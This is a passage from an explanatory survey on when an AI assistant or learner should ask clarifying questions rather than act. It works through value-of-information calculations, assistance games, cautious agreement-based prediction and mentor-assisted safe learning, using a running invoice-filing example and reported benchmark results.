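| Z: large, unpaid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With L at 10 and a one-minute question, the choices are the same as before: ask about X and Y, file Z without asking, and treat W as a tie. If a wrong guess wastes only 2 minutes, guessing is better for X, since it loses an expected 0.8 minutes and asking takes 1. No question about a single invoice is then worth asking, because the best guess between two options is wrong at most half the time, so its expected loss is at most the 1 minute the question takes.

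### When one answer serves many invoices

An answer about one invoice can also help the learner file others correctly. If L is still 2 and X, Y and W are all waiting, guessing all three has an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6 minutes. Asking about X takes 1 minute and ensures that X is filed correctly. It also lowers the chance of an error on Y from 0.3 to 0.1 and leaves the chance on W at 0.1. The expected total is then 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 minutes, so the question is worth asking even though no single invoice would justify it.

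When nobody is checking, the benefit of asking grows with the number of invoices. If 20 small unpaid invoices will arrive, a wrong guess about the rule could affect all of them. The expected loss is 20 × 0.8 = 16 minutes, which a one-minute question would prevent. But if the user is watching and corrects the first mistake, that correction also applies to the other 19. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.8 minutes, less than the time it takes to ask. The choice between guessing and asking therefore depends largely on whether anyone will be there to correct the guess.

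### When the most informative question is useless

For any question q, the general formula is

value(q) = smallest expected loss now − Σ P(a) × smallest expected loss after answer a,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. A learner with correct probabilities can't expect to lose by hearing a free answer, because it can always ignore it. But the value is zero if every answer would leave the learner's action unchanged.

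Suppose only W and Z are waiting, and L is 10 again. The question with the highest information gain, 0.97 bits, is about an invoice like X. If the user says X stays in the inbox, the rule is "over $10,000" and W stays there too. If the user says X belongs in Review, "every invoice" has a probability of only 0.25, so the learner's best guess is still to leave W in the inbox. Z goes to Review either way. The answer therefore resolves most of the uncertainty about the rule but doesn't change where the learner puts W or Z. Asking about W gains only 0.47 bits, but saves an expected minute of errors.

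Value of information also measures both the benefit of an answer and the burden of asking in minutes, so the learner can compare them directly. Bıyık and colleagues, by contrast, had to decide how many bits of information a question must provide to be worth asking.

### From one decision to a series

Ronald Howard set out this idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). LookOut, an early software assistant that Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), used similar reasoning. It read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

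Horvitz derives the threshold for acting by finding the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected utility. If B is the harm from acting when the user doesn't want it, and M is the harm from failing to act when the user does, this threshold is

p* = B / (B + M).

The formula works even when one error is worse than the other. Suppose that wrongly moving an invoice to Review wastes 2 minutes, but missing one that belongs there wastes 10. The threshold for moving an invoice is then 2/12, or about 0.17, so a learner that couldn't ask should move X to Review even though X has only a 0.4 chance of belonging there.

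LookOut could also do part of the job. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. When a system is unsure, Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly.

These calculations cover only the next question, which can be too short a horizon. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven options. Six are gambles, each with an even chance of two outcomes. The user likes both outcomes of one gamble, but the system doesn't know which gamble that is. Outcomes the user likes are worth about 0.95 and the rest about 0.05. The seventh is a safe option worth about 0.75.

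Before any questions, each gamble has an expected value of about 0.35. If the system learns that the user likes a particular outcome, the two gambles that include it rise to about 0.73. The safe option is still better, so no single answer can change the decision. A system that looks one question ahead gives every question a value of zero and takes the safe option. Yet two or three answers would identify the right gamble and raise the result to about 0.95, and the penalty for each question is only 0.02.

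Boutilier instead models the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a series of decisions by an agent that can't observe everything relevant to them, in this case what the user wants. Solving the POMDP gives the current question a value that accounts for later questions, but exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute. Boutilier's approximate version generally asked few questions, but often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

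### Assistance games

In a POMDP of this kind, the user only answers questions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the person as a second player. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what it depends on. Researchers now call this an *assistance game*. The players try to maximize

J = expected value of Σ γ^(t−1) R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ),

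where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The goal θ is what the robot has to infer.

The formula contains no bonus for certainty about θ, so asking is worthwhile only if it leads to better actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person's best strategy is not always to act as if the robot weren't there, and that good solutions include active teaching. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that reduces its uncertainty about a person when that uncertainty affects its own decisions.

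Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant gained a point for each correct block and lost a point for each wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and it learned to avoid the penalty. AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's actions and rewards from planning what to do. With its help, a simulated builder completed 80% of an average house and placed or broke 158 blocks, compared with 71% and 200 blocks when working alone.

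Real players also needed fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant learned from what they did without asking them anything in words. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

### Asking or shooting in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested one-step reasoning on a cooperative version of Battleship. A captain tries to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid, using at most 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions. A partner who can see the ships answers the questions.

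The researchers' program samples possible boards that fit what the captain knows. It picks the candidate question with the most information gain, then asks it only if

0.95 × expected chance of a hit after the answer > best chance of a hit now.

Suppose the best shot has a 50% chance of hitting, and an answer would raise this to an expected 60%. Multiplying 0.60 by the factor of 0.95, which slightly favours shooting now, gives 0.57. This is still more than 0.50, so the captain asks.

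With this program, the small model Llama-4-Scout went from winning 8% of its comparisons with human players to 82%. It also beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons, at about 1% of the cost. The method also worked in another game, Guess Who?, where help choosing questions and moves raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 72%.

Choosing questions by information gain almost eliminated Llama-4-Scout's redundant questions, which had made up 18.5% of the total, but raised its targeting score by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model still shot badly even though it had the answers. Calculating the probability of a hit on each square turned answers into good shots more reliably. The one-step rule mainly changed when the model asked its questions. On its own, Llama-4-Scout tended to use all 15 at the start, while people and GPT-5 averaged about eight and saved some for later.

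The captain who sank all the ships in the fewest shots won each comparison, and questions didn't count toward the total. The results are good evidence that explicit probabilities improve play, but because of this scoring they don't show that each answer was worth an interruption.

### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR applies the same reasoning to requests in ordinary language. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published in September 2026. It needs no extra training and works by prompting a language model several times before each decision:

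1. The model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. These scores become probabilities. In the question-answering test, there were five such intents.
2. It drafts a response and estimates how well this would satisfy each intent. The average, weighted by probability, gives the value of acting now.
3. It proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each intent would give, updates the probabilities, and drafts and scores a new response.
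4. It subtracts the cost of the question and the answer. If the best question still has a higher value than acting now, it asks that question and starts again with the user's real answer.

If the user can correct a response, the value of acting also includes what a correction would be worth:

value of acting = value of the response + expected value of trying again after a correction − expected cost of the correction.

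This term makes REVOIR ask less often when corrections are possible, because the user has to make a correction only if the response was wrong. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely intent, which assumes that users notice wrong responses.

### Results on household tasks

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The agent's questions go to a *simulated user*, a language model that has been told the true preferences. The table gives results for users whose preferences were not among the examples shown to REVOIR.

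| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the true preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as Reflection-DPO, a fine-tuned policy that satisfied about 44%. For users whose own preferences appeared among the examples, REVOIR reached 58.8% and Reflection-DPO 44.1%.

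The decision rule doesn't fully account for this result. The best version of REVOIR keeps a separate probability for each possible preference, such as "avoids dairy". Another version uses the same rule for asking but considers complete sets of preferences instead. Without examples, it satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences for new users, no more than ReAct. Value-of-information reasoning needs a good description of what the user might want before it can choose useful questions.

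### Corrections and reasoning effort

A comparison on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, better isolates the effect of the decision rule. One question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the answer depends on the version of the film. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a variant that used the same intents and costs but assigned value to certainty instead of a good response. Another language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, with a smaller and a larger allowance for message length.

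| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions + corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, small allowance | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large allowance | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, small allowance | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, large allowance | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 + 1.67 | 0.556 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |

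When users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. The total of questions and corrections also fell with the large allowance, from 5.57 to 3.85, but rose slightly with the small allowance, from 1.94 to 2.24. The goal of the information-gain variant was to become certain before answering, so it had no reason to rely on corrections.

The scores are close together, and ReAct had the highest in the table when corrections were possible. An assistant with no conversation scored 0.495, and one given the right answer to reword scored 0.619. On this test, REVOIR's main advantage was that it bothered the user less for about the same quality.

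More reasoning did not lead ordinary models to ask more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very little, and its answers didn't improve consistently. They found similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing an answer instead of deciding whether to ask. All three are small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

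Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed several answers instead of asking or guessing. When asked about Santa, it named the actors from four versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalize length. Listing every interpretation works for a film question, but a learner can't put the same invoice in both Review and the inbox.

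### Where the costs come from

A learner that weighs the benefit of a question against a penalty for asking needs someone to set that penalty, and in these tests the researchers set it by hand. On CondAmbigQA, messages carried no penalty up to a set length, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, so a short question went unpenalized however badly timed it was. On ADAPT, each question deducted 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so 20 questions would cancel out only one percentage point of satisfaction. REVOIR stopped after about two questions because it expected little benefit from more, so its restraint on ADAPT is weak evidence of how well it weighs a user's time.

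Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, varied the cost of asking. Their agent uses a similar one-step rule with a fixed cost per question. They compared it with agents that asked a set number of questions or kept asking until they reached a confidence threshold, tuning the number and the threshold for each cost. The task combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10.

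| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The agent did best at low and moderate costs without tuning. It also adapted to the stakes, continuing to ask about diseases after an agent with a confidence threshold would have stopped. At the highest cost, the best policy was never to ask, but the agent still asked, probably because it overestimated what the answers would be worth, and finished with a negative score. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

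Across four tasks, the agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In flight booking, the task closest to learning from demonstrations, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict the next one. The other tasks, like both of REVOIR's, began with a request or a guessing game.

The cost of a question also depends on what the user is doing, so it shouldn't be fixed. If the user is concentrating on something else, a question might take up 5 minutes instead of 1. Asking would then be the worst option for invoice X with L at 10, and the learner should leave the invoice for the user at a cost of 3. Horvitz recommended that assistants consider a user's attention and wait for a less distracting moment.

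The users in both recent studies were simulated too. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made theirs dismiss a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when the user couldn't correct it. Nine people also judged whether the answers in some of the conversations were satisfactory. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated one did.

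Even with the right costs, the decision to ask depends on the learner's probabilities. The learner that treated newly arrived invoices as random examples of the rule it was learning became overconfident and stopped asking about X, although guessing about X still had an expected cost of 4 minutes.

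## The case for acting only where all interpretations agree

On the most cautious view, a learner should use *unanimous prediction*, acting only when every remaining interpretation gives the same result. Such a learner would have kept asking about invoice X, however confident it became in "over $10,000", because the rule "unpaid" still fitted every demonstration and would have put X in Review. An interpretation with a probability of 0.01 can block an action just as one with 0.6 can, so mistaken probabilities do no harm.

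Acting only where all interpretations agree is most attractive when errors are serious. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) give the example of someone who asks a computer how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is a better answer than a wrong number.

### Three kinds of caution

Conservative generalization means extending demonstrations cautiously, but there are three ways to do this, and they lead to different actions.

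The learner could adopt the narrowest rule that fits the demonstrations, also called the least general generalization. If it can combine conditions, this rule is "over $10,000 and unpaid", which puts only Z in Review. The learner moves few invoices, but it also decides that X, Y and W don't belong in Review, without telling the user there was any doubt. With the earlier probabilities, that decision has a 40% chance of being wrong for X and 70% for Y. If a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes, the narrowest rule wastes an expected 12 minutes on the four invoices, compared with 8 for a learner that always picks the likelier result.

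The narrowest rule also depends on which rules the learner can express. If it can use ranges, "unpaid and between $12,400 and $15,000" is narrower still, so Z, at $20,000, stays in the inbox.

A learner that acts only where all interpretations agree files Z and refers X, Y and W to the user. Adding "over $10,000 and unpaid" to the version space doesn't change this, because that rule also puts Z in Review and the other rules already disagreed about X, Y and W. The total is 3 minutes if the user answers three questions, or 9 if the user has to file the three invoices.

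The third approach is to choose the action whose largest possible loss, across all the interpretations, is smallest. Suppose the user can't answer questions. Wrongly moving an invoice to Review wastes 2 minutes, failing to move one that belongs there wastes 10, and leaving it for the user takes 3. Moving invoice X can waste at most 2 minutes, so the learner moves it.

| Invoice | Narrowest rule | Agreement | Least harm in the worst case |
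|---|---|---|---|
| X: small, unpaid | not Review | refer to the user | Review |
| Y: large, paid | not Review | refer to the user | Review |
| W: small, paid | not Review | refer to the user | Review |
| Z: large, unpaid | Review | Review | Review |

The worst-case learner moves W even though W has only a 10% chance of belonging in Review. A learner that minimized expected loss would leave W in the inbox, because the expected loss is 1 minute for leaving it and 1.8 minutes for moving it.

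### Planning for the worst reward

Robots often use the worst-case approach, because a robot that has to get somewhere must choose a route even when it is unsure which one the person would want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which the engineer never considered, and may drive into it if it takes the reward function literally.

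Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted in the training environment. One version of the calculation works as if the robot had watched demonstrations of the behaviour that this reward produces there. Since the training environment had no lava, any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour, and the posterior leaves that weight wide open. The robot draws a sample of weights w from the posterior and picks the trajectory τ that maximizes

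min over sampled w of w · φ(τ),

where φ(τ) lists the trajectory's features. Suppose the sampled weights for an unfamiliar terrain are −20, 0 and 50. Their average is 10, so a robot that maximized expected reward would cross it. The worst-case robot goes round.

A worst-case planner also needs a reference point. If the robot records one route's features as all zeros, that route has a reward of zero under every set of weights, and the robot takes it unless the other route is better under every sampled set of weights. Recording the other route as zeros instead could reverse the choice, even though the routes are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Giving the starting position a reward of zero makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. Giving the average features from training a reward of zero makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. This worked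 best in their tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

In a simulated grid world, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no sensor for lava. Both robots did worse when the engineer's reward depended on a classifier that labelled every patch as grass, dirt or target. The classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to infer what the engineer wanted from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to identify what it was unsure about.

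Other researchers have applied the idea to learning from people. The robot in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) avoids terrain whose reward the demonstrations left uncertain. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) adds a setting that trades expected reward against risk. Its method can also measure the worst case relative to the demonstration. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018), a risk-averse robot behaved almost like an ordinary one when it had little uncertainty.

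### Checking agreement with two mappings

A learner with three rules can check whether they agree by running all of them. Khani and colleagues had to check agreement across an infinite set. Their system learns to translate questions about US geography into database queries. Suppose it has seen the queries for "area of Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "cities in Iowa", but hasn't been told which word produces which part of a query. "Area" might produce the instruction to look up an area while "of" produces nothing, or the other way round. The same doubt applies to "cities" and "in", so four mappings from words to query parts fit the examples. The system can answer "area of Ohio" because all four mappings translate it identically, but it answers "don't know" to "area in Ohio" because they give four different results.

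If C is the set of mappings that fit the training examples, the system answers only questions in the *safe set*

F = { x : M(x) is the same for every M in C }.

To check this without listing C, the system represents each mapping as a grid of numbers recording how many times each word produces each query part. If the numbers can be fractions, the mappings in C form a solid shape in a space with many dimensions. The system picks one mapping inside the shape and a second at random from a small ball around it. If mappings in C disagree about a question, those that agree with the first mapping form a slice with no thickness, and the second mapping has zero probability of landing on it. So if the two mappings give the same answer, then with probability 1 all the mappings in C do.

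Fractions make C larger, which can lead the system to decline a question it could have answered but can't lead it to give a wrong answer. Allowing negative numbers as well makes the test even simpler. A question is then safe exactly when the system can build it by adding and subtracting training examples:

"area of Ohio" = "cities in Ohio" − "cities in Iowa" + "area of Iowa".

The system can also use this to choose which examples to request, since an example it can already build would teach it nothing. Skipping those examples halved the number of labelled examples it needed to answer the same share of questions.

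### What 100% precision means

Khani and colleagues prove that every answer the system gives is right if the true mapping is among those it considers and the training examples contain no errors. Under these assumptions, no method could safely answer more questions. For any question outside the safe set, at least two mappings that fit the examples give different answers, and either might be the true one.

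They tested the system on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. It made no mistakes, whatever the number of training examples. With the full training set, it found the right query parts for 70% of the test questions and assembled complete queries for 59%, leaving the other 41% unanswered. The best system of the time had 91.1% precision and recall, so it would have got about 25 of the 280 questions wrong without indicating which. However, its developers had done more work to tailor it to the task.

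The proof doesn't fully explain the perfect score, because real questions violate the system's assumptions. The 59% amounts to about 165 answers, and a system with a true error rate of nearly 2% would answer all 165 correctly about one time in twenty. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that errors were rare, but it doesn't rule them out.

If the system allows for a certain number of errors in its training data, more mappings fit and the safe set shrinks. In tests on artificial data, precision stayed at 100% while the share of questions answered fell. Similarly, suppose the invoice learner allows that one of the user's two moves was a slip. "Under $13,000" then becomes possible, since it fits the $12,400 invoice. That rule would leave Z in the inbox, so the learner can no longer file Z without asking.

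### How many times it has to admit ignorance

Unanswered questions are less of a problem if they become rare. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a framework, KWIK, for studying how often a learner that must not make mistakes has to admit ignorance. Cases arrive one at a time, possibly in the order hardest for the learner. For each one, the learner either predicts the result or answers "I don't know" and is then shown it. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions must be accurate to within ε, and the number of "I don't know" answers must be limited. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) relates KWIK to the usual weighing of penalties, where it corresponds to an infinite penalty for a mistake and a finite penalty for abstaining.

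For a finite set H of possible rules and results without noise, the agreement rule gives at most

|H| − 1

Whenever the learner answers "don't know", at least two of the remaining rules disagree, so learning the right result eliminates at least one of them. With three invoice rules, the learner therefore refers at most two invoices to the user, however many arrive.

Li and colleagues describe a bar where one regular starts a fight on any night they come in, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who either person is. With 10 regulars, there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner has to admit ignorance at most 89 times. An owner who memorized what happened with each group of regulars might have to admit ignorance 1,024 times.

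The set of rules can even be infinite. If the task is to predict the distance from any point on a map to a hidden location, three "don't know" answers are enough, because three distances from points that aren't in a line fix the location. Noise raises the number considerably. Consider the user who sends small unpaid invoices to Review about four times in ten, on a whim. To be 95% sure of estimating that frequency to within 10 percentage points, the learner needs

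(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ) = 50 × ln 40 ≈ 185

observations.

For some kinds of rule, a learner that must never be wrong can end up answering "don't know" very often. Suppose the rule requires some unknown selection of 20 yes-or-no conditions to hold. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure, as the narrowest rule would, makes at most 21 mistakes. Li and colleagues show that a learner that must avoid mistakes may need a number of "don't know" answers that grows like 2^(n/2), where n is the number of conditions. For 20 conditions, that is about 1,000.

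The gap is even wider if the rule picks out exactly one combination of the 20 conditions. A learner that always guesses "no" makes a single mistake, but one that insists on certainty may have to see 2²⁰ − 1 cases, more than a million. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls requiring certainty "excessively strong" for this reason. Later work, such as *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), studies compromises in which the learner may make some mistakes as well as abstain. It is worth misfiling 21 invoices to avoid 1,000 questions, but not giving 21 wrong doses of a painkiller.

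### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

The KWIK bounds count questions but don't consider how bad a particular mistake would be. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can cause irreparable harm. At each step, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner's overall chance is the product of these probabilities. It never observes them. Its regret is

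(mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (learner's chance).

The learner should match the mentor while asking less and less often. To make this possible, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The added risk is at most a fixed number L times the distance between the two situations.

Assuming local generalization is not enough to prevent catastrophe. If the learner's questions become rare, its worst-case regret provably approaches 1, the highest possible value. The learner is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never does. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one region reveals nothing about the right action in the others. The learner never asks about most regions, so it has to guess there. Local generalization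 keeps the risk of each wrong guess small, but the total risk across all the guesses is large.

For example, suppose a learner makes a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 regions and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 regions. If half of its decisions in those regions are wrong, and each wrong one has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

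The result is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a learner could pick up in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Technically, the mentor's policy has to belong to a known class of limited complexity, and for some classes the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. The regret and the rate of questions can then both go to zero as the number of decisions grows. The algorithm combines two parts:

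1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks occasional questions at random to update the weights, and uses them to choose a proposed action.
2. It finds the most similar earlier case in which it asked and the mentor took the proposed action. If even that case is too different, it asks again.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and asking in unfamiliar cases limits the danger of each one.

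### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the learner's reward is its chance of avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards and lets actions lead to situations the learner can't get back from. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the learner can't tell which is which without trying one or being shown by a mentor.

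The 2025 algorithm also asks whenever the nearest relevant case is farther away than a threshold. For T decisions in situations described by n numbers, the threshold is T^(−1/(n+1)), so a learner that will make more decisions has to be stricter about what it treats as familiar. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and the rate of questions both go to zero as T grows. This holds even if there are infinitely many possible situations and nobody ever resets the learner. The learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, who may be far from perfect.

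The rate of questions can fall very slowly. The bound on their number grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers it takes to describe each situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million decisions is about 3% of them if n is 1, but 53% if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs to measure similarity perfectly and have a mentor available throughout.

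Asking in unfamiliar cases would still be a useful addition to the agreement rule. Suppose an unpaid invoice for $2 million arrives. All three rules would put it in Review, so a learner that relies only on agreement would file it without asking. A learner that also checks for familiarity would ask, because it has never seen an invoice like this one.

### When several answers are right

So far, each interpretation has given one right result for each case. But in many tasks a person would accept any of several results, such as different programs that do the same job, and a demonstration shows only one of them. An interpretation then specifies a set of acceptable results. Two interpretations can specify different sets that still have a result in common, which gives a cautious learner more opportunities to act.

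*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Under one interpretation, only the answer 0 is ever right. Under the other, both 0 and 1 are always right. Every demonstration shows 0, which fits both. Answering 0 to a new question is safe under either interpretation, but a learner that picks one and gives any answer it allows may answer 1, which is wrong if the first interpretation is correct. The paper shows that maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the model that makes the demonstrations most probable, can fail in this way.

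A learner can find such answers by majority vote, choosing the answer that the most remaining interpretations accept. If all of them accept an answer, the learner chooses it. If they have no acceptable answer in common, the next demonstration eliminates at least one interpretation. The learner therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes, where |R| is the number of interpretations. The agreement rule has the same bound, but on "don't know" answers instead of mistakes.

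Joshi and colleagues use a weighted vote to reduce the maximum number of mistakes to log₂|R|, where |R| is the number of interpretations. After each demonstration, the learner drops every interpretation that rejects the demonstrated answer. Among the rest, it doubles the weight of those that would have rejected its own answer. The learner had chosen the answer with the most weight behind it, so the doubling never adds more weight than the learner removes. The total therefore never rises above |R|, while the right interpretation's weight doubles with every mistake. With 1,024 interpretations, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes instead of 1,023. But it sees only another acceptable answer each time and isn't told whether its own was wrong. Such unreported mistakes are tolerable when the learner is drafting an essay, but not when it is making a payment.

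Demonstrations can also be much less informative than questions. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, construct a task with three possible answers. Under most interpretations, 1 is always acceptable, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the case. Under the one remaining interpretation, 2 and 3 are always acceptable and 1 never is. If the person never demonstrates 1, the learner can't tell which kind of interpretation is right, and no answer to a new case is acceptable under all of them. One question, whether 1 would be acceptable in the new case, is enough to resolve this. If the reply is yes, the learner can always answer 1, and if it is no, the learner can always answer 2.

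Hanneke and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of possible answers, whether demonstrations are enough depends on what small groups of interpretations have in common. If each case has at most ℓ acceptable answers, only groups of up to ℓ + 1 interpretations need checking, because any larger collection with no answer in common contains a group of that size or smaller that also has none. The number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of ε can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, compared with 1/ε if the person lists every acceptable answer. With three acceptable answers, cutting the error rate to a tenth of its current level could take about 1,000 times as many demonstrations, but only about 10 times as many full lists.

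### When holding back does harm

The case for acting only on agreement assumes that holding back is fairly safe. This is true of an invoice the user will see later that day. But if the office automatically pays everything left in the inbox, leaving a suspicious invoice there amounts to approving it. A system that answers "don't know" may also harm someone in severe pain if nobody else is available to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would go round a pot of gold just as it goes round lava. For this reason, they expect it will be important to ask the designer follow-up questions.

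Ignoring probabilities also wastes time when they are roughly right. If the only interpretation that implies a different action has a probability of 0.001, a one-minute question is worth asking only if a mistake would waste more than 1,000 minutes. A learner following the agreement rule asks anyway, so one far-fetched interpretation can prevent it from acting in many routine cases.

A learner could drop far-fetched interpretations from its list, but agreement among the rest protects the user only if the correct one is still there. If it isn't, the remaining interpretations can agree and still all be wrong, so the learner gets no warning. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

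Considering every possible rule would not solve this either. The rules that fit the demonstrations would then split evenly on every new case, as in Mitchell's water-sport example, so a learner that waited for agreement would never act. The learner can act only because it has excluded most rules in advance, and the user may have meant one of the excluded rules. If the user wanted "invoices from this supplier" in Review and Z comes from another company, all three of the learner's rules agree on Z, and the learner files it wrongly. Adding the supplier rule to the list would prevent that mistake, but the learner could then no longer act on any of the four invoices without asking.

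## The case for training a model to decide when to ask

An engineer who writes an asking policy for the invoices has to list the rules the user might mean, give each one a probability and estimate how long a question takes. For an agent that repairs software or plans trips, nobody could list everything a user might have left unsaid. Some questions are also harder to answer than others. A user can paste in an error message in seconds, but may not know the order in which a program's components run.

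Some researchers therefore want models to learn which questions lead to better results by training on many conversations. The engineer then only has to decide how to score a finished conversation. That score is the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Why rating single replies favours guessing

Developers commonly train language models on ratings of single replies, in which a person reads a conversation and compares possible next messages. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this makes models less likely to ask. Raters can't see what a question would lead to, so they may prefer an answer that looks complete.

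Suppose ten raters compare two responses to invoice X, the small unpaid one. One response leaves it in the inbox, and the other asks where it belongs. Six raters have "over $10,000" in mind, so they think leaving it is correct and prefer that to asking. If the majority decides, the model learns to guess, even though the guess is wrong for the other four.

Zhang and colleagues instead score each response after a further exchange. If the model asks a question, simulated users with different intentions answer it, and the model then gives its final answer. The score is the share of users who get what they wanted. For X, asking satisfies all ten users, while guessing satisfies only six. For Z, which every rule puts in Review, asking and guessing both satisfy everyone. The method breaks ties in favor of the direct answer, so the model doesn't learn to ask about Z.

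On factual questions, models trained to ask in this way scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained with single-reply ratings. But these models asked every time, and learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate.

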